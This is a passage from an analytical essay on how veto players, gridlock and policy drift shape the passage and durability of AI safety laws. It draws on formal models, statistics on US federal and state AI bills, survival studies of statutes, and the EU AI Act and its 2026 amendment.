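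Austen-Smith and colleagues predict that wasteful rules are most common when circumstances change quickly and the players are moderately polarized. Players who nearly agree can count on each other to repeal a good rule when it stops working, and players who are very far apart would disagree about repealing even a wasteful one. As an illustration, they suggest that some Republicans may have blocked a carbon tax because the regulations they got instead, the 2015 power plant rules, would be easier to undo. They quote the conservative commentator Jim Manzi, who called a carbon tax a "one-way door" in 2008. The example fits the theory but doesn't test it, since Republicans had other reasons to dislike a new tax.

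Wasteful rules can also be harder to repeal than efficient ones. Austen-Smith and colleagues mention an argument by Baldursson and von der Fehr (2007) that pollution quotas work like property rights, which makes them difficult to tighten or remove. An AI licensing system might also become hard to tighten or remove if license holders came to value its protection from new competitors. A wasteful rule may therefore be harder to repeal if it creates a group that profits from it than if it mostly burdens people.

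In the table, the expiring rule is better for both parties than the clumsy one, but an expiry date may not always prevent wasteful rules. Austen-Smith and colleagues report an example in which the players choose the wasteful rule even though sunset clauses cost nothing. They also point out that a sunset clause forces legislators to vote on a fixed date whether or not anything has changed.

### Agreeing to let somebody else adjust the rule

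Legislators who can't agree on a change may still agree to let an agency make changes. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012, final version 2014) models policy drift as a random shock after a statute passes. Changing the statute takes a supermajority, so the legislature often can't correct the drift. But it can write the statute to let an agency choose from a range of policies after the agency observes the shock.

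To see why legislators might want this, suppose a law produces a strictness of 6, and one pivotal legislator wants 2 while another wants 10. Drift will move the result to 3 or 9 with equal probability. Both results lie between the two ideal points, so the legislators could not agree to correct either one. Callander and Krehbiel assume that a legislator's loss is the square of the distance from the ideal point. Each legislator's loss is 16 if the result stays at 6, but averages 25 if it drifts. Both therefore gain from an agency that holds the result at 6, even though they disagree about how strict the law should be.

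Callander made the same point about taxes in an interview with Andrews (2015), *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics*. Politicians who disagree about whether the top rate should be 33 or 39 percent can agree that its effects should be steady as the economy rises and falls. They can't write a contract that binds a future Congress, so they give the job to an agency. The supermajority requirement helps by making it harder for a later Congress to interfere with the agency.

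In Callander and Krehbiel's model, delegating to an agency usually leaves some of the instability in place, because whoever controls the legislative agenda can use the threat of drift to extract a better deal from the other legislators. The agency also has its own view of the right outcome, and legislators will hesitate to empower one whose view is far from theirs.

The model assumes that the agency knows no more than the legislators. This understates the case for delegation if, as is probable, an agency's engineers would understand a new AI system better than a senator would. But the model also assumes that the agency can offset drift completely and immediately. An AI regulator that learned about a new danger a year late, or that depended on companies for its information, would provide less of the steadiness that makes delegation attractive.

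### Effort spent on writing good proposals

All of these models take the list of possible policies as given, but writing a workable AI law takes time and expertise. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, model a single decision in which the available policies depend on drafters' effort. Drafters on the left and the right can each work to improve a bill's quality, meaning features that everyone values, such as lower costs or competent administration. A centrist then picks a bill, and two veto players, one on each side, can block it.

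In the simplest case, there is one drafter, whose ideal policy is at 10. The centrist's ideal is at 0 and the status quo is at −2. The drafter loses three times as much utility producing a unit of quality as each player gains from it. With no veto players, the drafter would propose a policy at 3.3 with just enough quality to win the centrist's vote, and the centrist would be no better off than under a policy at 0 with no added quality. Hirsch and Shotts's formulas show that an opposing veto player changes this outcome.

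| Position of the opposing veto player | Position of the bill | Value to the centrist |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.0 | 12 |
| −4 | 0.7 | 17 |
| −6 | −0.7 | 12 |
| −8 | No bill | −4 |

To win over the veto player, the drafter moves toward the center and writes a better bill, both of which benefit the centrist. If the veto player is too extreme, the drafter gives up and the status quo stays.

When there are drafters on both sides, veto players can also hurt the centrist by discouraging one side from competing. Hirsch and Shotts find that the centrist is better off without veto players who are very moderate or very extreme, but may benefit from ones who are somewhat extreme. In that case, the side that dislikes the status quo tends to write a moderate, high-quality bill, and the side that likes it may write nothing. They argue that the Senate has followed this pattern as its pivotal members have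 grown further apart since the 1970s, moving from both parties writing bills, to a majority that writes and a minority that obstructs, and finally to gridlock.

This suggests that a veto over AI rules is not always a loss for safety. Having to win over skeptics might produce a law with clearer definitions and cheaper compliance. But the benefit depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as quality, and people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous may also disagree about whether a thorough testing program is competent administration or waste.

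### Waiting and regulating early

The skeptics' refusal reflects what economists call option value, the benefit of putting off a decision that is hard to reverse when evidence is coming. In the two-party example, refusing a permanent rule is worth 2 more to the skeptics than accepting it.

But some harms are hard to reverse too. Suppose that going without a rule today carries a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that the rule would prevent and that would be worth −30 to the skeptics. Refusing is now worth −2 to them, so they accept the permanent rule, which is worth −1. If they thought the chance was 1 in 20, refusing would be worth −0.5 and they would still refuse. The dividing line is 1 in 15, so two people who agree on everything else in the example could reach opposite conclusions about timing if one puts the chance slightly above that and the other slightly below.

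A rule that expires is worth 3 to the skeptics at any of these probabilities, so they never have to choose between preventing the accident and keeping their options open. Such a rule would be less attractive if it did damage that its expiry couldn't undo, for example by driving researchers abroad or delaying a medical discovery.

The option value of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If a government can find out how dangerous AI systems are only by making companies report incidents, it will know no more next year than it does now. The skeptics would then face the same gamble and refuse again, so waiting would be worth nothing to them. This is a good argument for starting with duties to report and test, because they produce the evidence needed to decide on stricter rules.

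Austen-Smith and colleagues describe a 2010 model by Strulovici in which a majority may discover from a trial that a new policy benefits them and then keep it. Anyone who expects to be in the losing minority therefore has a reason to oppose the trial. Companies that oppose even light reporting duties may be doing so for this reason, though the cost of complying would also explain their opposition.

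### How well the assumptions fit AI rules

AI rules fit the basic set-up well. The facts change quickly, several players can usually block a change, and most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them. The ban on side payments fits less well. In the two-party example, after bad news the skeptics would lose 8 under the rule while the enthusiasts would gain only 1, so a concession worth 2 on another issue would persuade the enthusiasts to agree to repeal. If the skeptics could count on such a deal, they would accept the permanent rule. Austen-Smith and colleagues assume that they can't, because no outside party could enforce the promise.

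No one has tested whether politicians think this far ahead about AI. Some may care mainly about the next election, which would make them more willing to accept a permanent rule. Others may expect their party to control the government soon and so worry less about repeal. Researchers could test the theory by looking for legislators who oppose a permanent AI rule but would vote for the same rule with an expiry date. If there are few, fear of lock-in is probably not what blocks AI laws.

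Most of Dziuda and Loeper's results also assume that the same player is always keener on the rule. This may not hold for AI, where a party could favor strict rules under one president and oppose them under the next. In one example in their draft, letting the players' preferences vary independently made the voting bias thousands of times larger, although one might expect players to vote less stubbornly when nobody knows who will want what.

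The models described so far also give legislators unlimited time. Loeper summarizes a later model, also developed with Dziuda, in which the government can pass only one reform at a time and has to choose between a divisive subject and one on which the parties mostly agree. A government run by one party tends to spend its time on its own divisive projects. A divided government can't pass those, which leaves time for reforms that both parties support. An AI safety bill that both parties mildly liked might therefore have a better chance under divided government, even though it has more veto players.

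## Statistical studies of which laws get passed, including AI bills

If the models are right, governments whose veto players want very different things should pass fewer important laws. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested this on labor law. He searched an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labor law for significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions, and found 75 in 15 western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments produced fewer when their member parties were further apart ideologically, and more when they stayed in office longer or differed more from the government before them.

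Seventy-five laws is about one per country every two years, which leaves little to compare. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used a far larger sample in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They read more than 1,000 reports on 13 countries and recorded about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labor, tax and economic policy over roughly 20 years. They placed each governing party on a left–right scale according to its election manifesto, then measured the gap between the leftmost and rightmost parties in each government.

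Angelova and colleagues found that, across all governments, disagreement between governing parties made no difference to the number of reforms. They found a clear effect only in coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, and not in minority governments or coalitions with more parties than they needed for a majority. Where there was an effect, going from very little disagreement to a great deal meant 5.6 fewer reforms a year, about 32 percent of the average. Tsebelis got the same pattern when he split his own data by type of government, though he had few cases.

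This supports the critics who doubt that every coalition partner has a veto. If a party's partners can outvote it, its objections apparently don't delay legislation much. A minority government has to satisfy opposition parties that Tsebelis's count leaves out.

The study is less useful for comparing countries because its main models compare each country with itself over time, so permanent features such as a strong upper chamber cancel out. These models can show that a country passes fewer reforms under a quarrelsome coalition than under a harmonious one, but not that Germany passes fewer than Britain because it has more veto players.

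Angelova and colleagues also found that governments passed about a quarter more reforms in recession years, and that they passed more when they differed more from their predecessors, as in Tsebelis's data.

### Divided government in the United States

The United States always has the same three institutional veto players, so researchers usually compare periods when one party controls the presidency and both chambers with periods of divided government. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew listed 267 major laws passed between 1947 and 1990, based on the judgments of journalists at the time and of policy specialists looking back. Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?* reports that he found an average of 13 major laws per Congress under one-party control and 12 under divided government.

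Binder (2015), in *The Dysfunctional Congress*, points out that Krehbiel's pivots could explain why the averages were so close, because even a party that controls the House, the Senate and the presidency usually needs votes from some opposition senators to end a filibuster.

Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, argued that Mayhew had combined two lists of laws that relate differently to divided government. Laws that journalists recognized as landmarks at the time were about 30 percent rarer under divided government, while laws that only specialists recognized later were more common. Howell and colleagues trust the journalists' list more as a record of congressional politics. They also sorted all 17,663 public laws from 1945 to 1994 into four levels of importance. Divided government made no real difference to the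 number of laws just below landmark level and increased the number of trivial ones.

That last result suggests that counts of AI laws can mislead. A divided government could pass more AI laws than a united one but fewer that bind developers, if most of its laws set up study groups.

Over a longer period, party control seems to have a real but limited effect. Ansolabehere, Palmer and Benjamin Schneer compiled significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010. Unified control was associated with one additional significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth, but it could not explain the long-run trends in how much Congress passed.

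Binder objects that Mayhew's count of laws needs a denominator, because a Congress that passes few laws may be deadlocked or may have little on its agenda. She therefore listed the issues raised in unsigned *New York Times* editorials, whether or not the newspaper wanted action, and calculated the share on which Congress and the president failed to act. *Going Nowhere*, published by Brookings, gives her estimates for 1951 to 1996.

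| Change | Estimated effect on gridlock |
|---|---|
| One-party control gives way to divided government | +8% |
| House and Senate move further apart | +13% |
| Filibuster threat increases | +6% |
| Centrists' share of members rises from 19% to 34% | −10% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because one estimate compares divided with unified government, while the other three are for a shift from well below average to well above it. Still, disagreement between the chambers seems to matter at least as much as party control. This fits Tsebelis's theory fairly well, since the number of institutional veto players stayed the same throughout and only the distance between them changed. Binder acknowledges that other researchers have questioned how she measures that distance.

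Gridlock has increased since then. By 2012, according to Brookings' *Polarized We Govern?*, Congress was failing to act on about 75 percent of prominent issues.

Gridlock on AI safety would be difficult to measure with Binder's procedure, because an issue joins the agenda only when editorial writers take it up. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes an AI agent that automates the procedure. For the Congress of 2019–2020, the agent listed ten issues, including "Tech Regulation and Privacy" but nothing specific to AI. By this measure, Congress could not have been deadlocked over AI safety in those years, even if the country needed a rule.

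### AI bills in Congress

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. In *From Proposals to Enactment*, they report that only 4.23 percent reached a terminal outcome (Congress passed the bill or voted it down), compared with 6.25 percent of all bills.

Their breakdown of what happened to the bills doesn't quite match the headline:

| Outcome | Bills |
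|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired | 14 |
| Reached the calendar but got no vote | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Voted down | 1 |

These add up to 146 bills, not 150, and the four that passed or lost a vote make up 2.7 percent of the total. The conclusion holds with either total, since only three bills passed and none of them was about AI safety. But the gap between AI bills and other bills is uncertain because it amounts to only about five bills. At the rate for all bills, about nine of the 150 would have passed or lost a vote.

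Khan and colleagues' collection also seems narrow. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, so one year's bills outnumber their total for almost nine years. Researchers evidently disagree about how closely a bill must relate to AI to be counted.

Tracking bills one by one also misses those that become law as part of larger bills, which is common in Congress. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, so a researcher who followed only the stand-alone version would record it as having failed.

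Khan and colleagues then used a regression with 12 explanatory variables to study which bills stall. Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Whether the sponsors came from both parties made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues suggest that a broader coalition brings more debate, which slows a bill down.

The stalling may also come first. Members can add their names while a bill waits in committee, so a bill that waits longer has more time to collect sponsors. The statistical evidence is thin too. The p-value for sponsors is 0.027, but the usual threshold when testing 12 variables at once is about 0.004. This comparison would not apply if the reported figure already includes that correction. Khan and colleagues also recommend sunset clauses to speed up enactment, but they present no data on whether bills with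 such clauses pass more often.

### AI bills in the states

State legislatures have passed enough AI bills to support a more detailed analysis. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues studied 1,419 bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. They used a two-stage hurdle model, which first estimates what gets a bill to a floor vote and then what turns the bills that got there into law. The main barrier to a floor vote was referral to a specialist committee. For bills that reached a vote, the deciding factor was whether the two parties were aligned. States were enacting AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

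Other counts suggest the comparison with Congress is about right. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues started from 181 state bills in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, and Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 over a slightly later period.

| Source | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, Congress, 2017–2025 | 150 | 3 | 2% |
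| Parinandi and colleagues, states, 2018–2022 | 181 | 27 | 15% |
| *Local US officials' views*, states, 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| VCU, states, 2019–2024 | Nearly 900 | 142 | About 16% |

Two of the three state figures are close to 16 percent, which is eight times the 2 percent in Congress. Most states have the same veto players as the federal government except for the filibuster. But state legislatures generally enact a larger share of their bills on any subject than Congress does, so the gap alone does not show that the absence of a filibuster helps AI bills pass. To isolate the effect of the filibuster on AI rules, a researcher would have to compare AI bills with other bills in the same legislature, and similar AI bills across legislatures.

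The models in earlier sections don't account for the finding about committees. In Krehbiel's model, the median member can put any proposal to a vote. In practice, most AI bills die before anyone votes on them, and the record rarely shows why. A committee chair may have opposed the bill, or the committee may have run out of time. In North Carolina, for example, a bill with enforcement provisions won favorable reports from two committees in the spring of 2025 and then stopped at a third, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026).

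Expert committees may also help laws pass. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a finding that states with AI committees, which mostly study the subject and publish recommendations, were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This may instead be because states already keen to regulate were more likely to set up such committees.

A bill's content also affects its chances of passing. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 state bills into three themes. By October 20, 2025, 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6 percent) had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of the bills on transparency and trust and a still smaller share of the bills to protect individuals. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills did well because they mostly set up ordinary institutions and met little ideological resistance.

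Some AI bills create task forces or allocate money rather than regulate AI, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the number of AI laws to measure how strictly a state regulates it. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes Dean Ball, then a White House technology official, as estimating that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 state bills were substantive regulation. The figure of 1,000 bills nevertheless became central to a fight in Congress over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*.

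Timing also distorts the pass rates, because a bill's adoption is known immediately but its failure often becomes certain only when the legislature adjourns. Of the 114 governance bills, 44 had passed by October 2025 and 64 were still active. The pass rate was therefore 39 percent across all the bills, or 88 percent across the 50 that had reached an outcome.

Failed bills also attract less attention. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can analyze policy, at first found no failures among recent bills. It had included only bills with published evidence behind them, which excluded the one failed bill because nobody had published an analysis of it.

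### Party control as a measure of disagreement

Researchers rarely know what each veto player wants from an AI rule, so they use party labels. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions associated with many or few AI bills. States introduced many bills if they leaned Democratic and had young populations, or if they had high incomes and a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states introduced few.

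The Consumer Federation of America found that California and Illinois ranked first and second for active AI bills but only 12th and 34th for bills signed into law. Of the 219 signed bills in its count, 62 percent came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Legislators can introduce bills with little effort and may do so mainly to get attention, so the number of bills is a poor guide to how much a state needs a rule or how likely it is to adopt one.

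Denford and colleagues' study of bill passage comes closest to testing for vetoes. One of the four combinations associated with bills not passing was a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state, and they suggest that Republican legislators may stall bills to deny the governor a victory. Veto-player theory would predict this, but the combination was the weakest of the four. The study also measured how the state's voters lean, not which party controlled the legislature, and it counted bills that were still active as not passed. The strongest combination was a weak business environment alone, which they interpret as a lack of outside pressure to move bills along.

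Parinandi and colleagues followed each state year by year to see when it first adopted an AI law. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt one, although the evidence was weak, and the average ideology of the legislature made no significant difference. Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer adoptions, possibly because legislators worried about how AI laws would look when voters were anxious about jobs.

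Parinandi and colleagues report the most suggestive result for veto-player theory in a footnote. They had to drop a variable for whether one party controlled both chambers because it predicted adoption perfectly. Presumably no state with a split legislature adopted an AI law. Only a handful of states had split legislatures in those years, so this could easily be chance.

Party control can also hide disagreement. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so a study based on party labels would record three veto players in agreement. A study could also make the opposite mistake and count a minority party as a veto player. Khan and colleagues found that alignment between the parties determines whether a state bill becomes law, but in a state that one party controls, the minority usually has no veto. Bills that both parties like may pass more often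 because they are mild, or because they cover subjects on which nearly everyone agrees, such as sexual deepfakes.

Votes on actual bills are better evidence of what legislators want. Parinandi and colleagues analyzed roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022 and treated consumer protection bills separately from the rest, which mostly promote economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills, but the parties did not clearly divide on the others.

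Even on consumer protection, a Republican had an estimated 84 percent chance of voting yes, compared with 99.8 percent for a Democrat. Bills that reach a final vote nearly always pass, so these votes leave out the bills that opponents stopped earlier. The votes also predate the laws on frontier models, and a legislator's vote on facial recognition may reveal little about their view of safety testing.

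But AI votes went from less partisan than the average state vote in 2019 to more partisan than average by 2022. If that trend has continued, party control now predicts who would block an AI rule better than it did when Parinandi and colleagues collected their data.

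## Studies of how long laws last and what gets them amended

Counts of new laws leave out what happens to a law after it takes effect. Researchers study this with survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to estimate how long patients survive an illness and how much a treatment helps. For laws, it estimates the hazard, the chance that Congress will repeal or amend a law in a given period if the law has survived until then.

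### Politics at enactment and politics afterward

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend a significant law if the law had passed under divided government or when the House and Senate disagreed strongly. Their explanation is that a strong, united coalition can protect its preferences against later change in a way that a mixed coalition can't. Later politics and court rulings also mattered, but Maltzman and Shipan put more weight on who passed the law.

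The political scientist Jordan Ragusa came to a different conclusion about repeals. He followed the landmark laws on Mayhew's list from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed any of their provisions. As he explains in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), laws passed under divided government were more durable, although the difference appeared only when he could follow the laws for long enough. Later divided government also cut the hazard of repeal by 25 percent, and the hazard was 20 percent lower if the party that had passed the law still controlled at least one chamber.

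The two results may be compatible. Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, including ones that strengthen a law, while Ragusa counted only repeals. A compromise between two parties might need frequent amendments without either party wanting to repeal it. It might also survive elections better, as in the three-party example, where the center party's rule could withstand a moderate shift of opinion in either direction.

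Ragusa used his model to forecast repeals of President Barack Obama's health care law, which was then a few months old. He estimated a 52 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision if Republicans won only the House in 2010, but warned that the law's huge size accounted for much of that estimate. Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that many Democrats also disliked. The drive to repeal the whole law failed in 2017. Ragusa's measure would count the 2011 change as a repeal, but it would not capture how much more was at stake in 2017.

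Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later collected major repeals from 1877 to 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015), these came in bursts, when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned from a long spell in the minority. Repeals were rarer when the House and Senate were further apart, as veto-player theory predicts. But party factors had the largest effects, according to Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. A model based only on the distance between veto players would miss this, because it doesn't account for the laws a party comes to want repealed during a long spell in the minority.

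In a 2010 study, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal programs rather than statutes, covering all 2,059 set up between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a program in its first ten years had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of changing or ending, and a 1 percent chance of ending outright. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programs would change or end within a decade, and about a tenth would end. The risk was greater when the current Congress differed more from the one that had created the program. Programs became safer after about ten years, partly because officials and interest groups had organized to defend them. In Ragusa's study, the risk of repeal also peaked at about ten years.

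AI safety rules may be easier to remove than spending programs. Hacker's account of welfare politics, discussed below, starts from the observation that cutting a program hurts a few people badly and helps everyone else slightly, so the losers fight harder. Repealing a duty to report AI incidents would instead save developers money at once, while the public would lose a little protection that most people never knew they had. A yearly audit requirement like the one in Illinois might last longer, since the auditors would have a reason to defend it.

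Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws. Maltzman and Shipan's result would suggest that the laws will last, while Ragusa's would suggest that they may be easier to repeal. The evidence about federal programs suggests that the laws' survival depends mainly on whether Republicans win power in those states. However, none of these studies covers state legislatures, and the filibuster gives old laws extra protection in Congress.

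### Drift and lock-in

Some laws remain in force but lose their effect through policy drift. Most American social programs survived conservative attempts to cut them, but *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) argued that they protected people less and less because the risks people faced had changed and the programs hadn't. Some of this drift was accidental, but opponents also caused it deliberately by blocking updates. In the early 1990s, for example, private health plans were covering fewer people, and opponents defeated a plan to make up the difference. One veto player can block an update, so drift suits opponents who can't repeal a program.

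The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is an example of drift in technology law. Police needed a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but they could get older messages with a subpoena, which requires much less evidence. In 1986 people usually downloaded their email, and few left anything on a server for six months. Free webmail later let them keep everything there, so the same rule let police get years of private correspondence with a subpoena.

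In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and large providers began to require one nationwide. The House voted 419–0 in 2016 to update the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, but the bill's sponsors withdrew it in a Senate committee after another senator tried to add new powers for the FBI. Congress did amend other parts of the act in 2001 and 2018, so a study that counts amendments would classify it as a law that Congress kept up to date.

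Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, is closer to lock-in. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both called for its repeal in 2020, and Congress would probably not pass it in the same form today. But Democrats mostly complain that platforms leave up too much harmful material, while Republicans mostly complain that they take down too much. The law therefore falls inside the gridlock interval even though many members of both parties dislike it. The parties did agree about sex trafficking, and in 2018 Congress removed the protection for sites that facilitate it. The Senate passed that change 97–2.

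Fixed numbers in laws are especially prone to drift. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) gives the example of a federal tax on machine guns and some other firearms, which Congress set at $200 in 1934. The tax was then worth more than $4,000 in today's money and deterred most buyers, but inflation has since removed about 95 percent of its value. The article suggests that politicians sometimes choose rigid numbers because they hold up well in court, where judges like clear rules and people harmed by drift struggle to show who injured them.

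The computing thresholds in state AI bills have the same weakness. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, expect them to cover many more models than legislators intended. New York's revenue threshold will also cover more companies as prices rise and the industry grows.

### Other old technology laws

| Rule | What went out of date | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| US Electronic Communications Privacy Act (1986) | Weak protection for email older than 180 days | A court ruling in 2010; the 180-day rule stayed in the statute |
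| US Section 230 (1996) | Broad immunity from a time of small websites | A narrow exception by Congress in 2018 |
| EU E-Commerce Directive (2000) | Few duties for very large platforms | The Digital Services Act of 2022, which kept the immunity and added duties |
| California furniture flammability standard (1975) | A flame test that manufacturers passed by using harmful chemicals | A new test from a state agency in 2013 |

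The E-Commerce Directive protected companies that host other people's content, as long as they removed illegal material once they knew about it. Only the Commission could propose a change, and it did not do so until December 2020. Parliament and the Council then agreed on the Digital Services Act in less than two years. The long delay therefore seems to have come from the Commission as agenda setter, although it may have held back because it expected governments to refuse.

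California's furniture standard required the foam in sofas and chairs to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers complied by adding flame retardants, and many sold the same furniture across the country. When health concerns forced one chemical off the market, they switched to others, because the foam still had to pass the test. Bills to change the standard failed in the legislature after heavy lobbying by chemical companies. In June 2012 Governor Jerry Brown told the responsible agency to rewrite it. The agency adopted a test of whether the cover fabric smolders, which manufacturers can pass without chemicals in the foam.

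These rules are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they are weak evidence of how often technology rules get stuck. They do show how courts and agencies can correct rules when legislators are deadlocked. A court changed the email rule and an agency changed the furniture standard, and neither needed a new statute to act.

### Sticky statutes and the common law

Dickinson and Frazier argue that AI statutes will be hard to change once passed, because companies reorganize around a new law and the compliance industry that grows up around it lobbies to keep it. One large state's law can also become a national standard, as the furniture rule did. They would accept statutes that expire, that take effect only once an agency can enforce them, or that require a review of results. But they doubt that politicians will write such laws, because voters reward visible action.

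The furniture rule supports them on lobbying, but it is a poor example of a sticky statute because an agency wrote it and an agency replaced it. The figures for federal programs suggest that Congress revisits its work fairly often, and the EU amended its AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. Stickiness also has benefits, because companies won't invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind, as Maltzman and Shipan point out in a report on their research. An AI developer that expected a testing law to last only two years would have little reason to build a good testing team.

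Dickinson and Frazier prefer to rely instead on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot spreads a damaging lie about someone, or a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, judges can apply existing rules on defamation, negligence and defective products. A question such as whether the company took reasonable care doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have predicted. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies, from the printing press to video games, have set off a cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation.

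Judges have adapted old rules to new machines. In 1916, fifty years before Congress passed a major car safety law, New York's highest court let a man whose car had collapsed sue Buick, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer.

Courts are slow. A radio host sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. By then, OpenAI had released several newer models. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be good when the alternative is locking in mistakes. That is reasonable for defamation, where waiting two years for a ruling does limited damage.

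The argument for leaving rules to judges is less convincing where courts lock in their own mistakes. In 1992, the Supreme Court confirmed that a state could make a company collect sales tax only if the company had a physical presence there. Online shopping made the rule obsolete, yet the Court kept it until 2018. The case concerned the Constitution, not the common law, but precedent binds judges in both. This judge-made rule stayed out of date about as long as the email rule in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986.

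The common law also works badly for harms that are too large to compensate. Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only $50 million. It would therefore lose money on a $200 million precaution that removed the danger, even though society would benefit. Similarly, Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits, and most victims received only a fraction of what it owed them. Some AI accidents might also kill the people who would have sued.

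Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may call for targeted and temporary statutes. Frontier AI laws mostly address risks of that kind, so Dickinson and Frazier disagree with supporters of a law like SB 53 mainly about how likely the dangers are and whether the law should expire.

Dickinson also describes what legal scholars call ossification, in which making a rule becomes so burdensome and legally risky that agencies stop updating their rules. They rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and harder for the public to hold to account. Dickinson concludes that attempts to tailor rules to a technology can leave the law less adaptable.

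Ossification doesn't depend on the number of veto players, since a government with only one could still require too many analyses from its agencies. It also isn't inevitable, as the California agency showed when it replaced the furniture test 17 months after the governor's order, after leaving it in place for 37 years. The main obstacle there seems to have been a lack of political will.

### Laws that last because they work

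Survival studies can show that a law lasted, but rarely why. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that polarization has made many important American statutes almost impossible to amend, including the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. He may be right, but a survival model would not distinguish these statutes from laws that lasted because people still wanted them.

Close referendums offer better evidence. *How long do policy changes matter* compares proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. The two groups had almost the same support, so a lasting difference between them must come from the result of the vote, not from the proposals' popularity at the time. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Many of the failed proposals passed within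 a few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing.

A few votes can therefore determine for a very long time whether a policy is in place. If AI rules behave the same way, a safety law that narrowly fails may stay off the books for as long as one that narrowly passes stays on them. But the comparison can't show that vetoes are the reason, because voters might come to like whatever policy they have, or campaigners might lose interest.

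To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the people who could repeal a law still wanted it. They rarely have this evidence, though the 419–0 vote on email shows that at least the House no longer supported the 180-day rule. For AI laws, researchers could start collecting it now by asking legislators every year or two whether they would pass the same law again.

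## Case history: the EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU took about 39 months to adopt the AI Act but only about eight to amend it, although both required the agreement of the Commission, the Council and Parliament. If vetoes protect existing laws as well as they block new ones, the Act should have been harder to change.

| Step | AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes | April 2021 | November 2025 |
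| Council settles its position | December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament settles its position | June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | March 2024 (523–46) | 16 June 2026 (423–57) |
| Council's final approval | May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The comparison favors the amendment, because changing parts of a law takes less work than writing a whole one. Eight months is still quick, since the EU needed almost that long just to complete the formalities after negotiators reached a deal on the original Act.

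### How the Act passed

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices and set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, which have no single use.

The governments began adding general-purpose systems to the text during their negotiations, but their position of December 2022, adopted a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, left the details to a later Commission measure. Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties directly on the companies that build the models.

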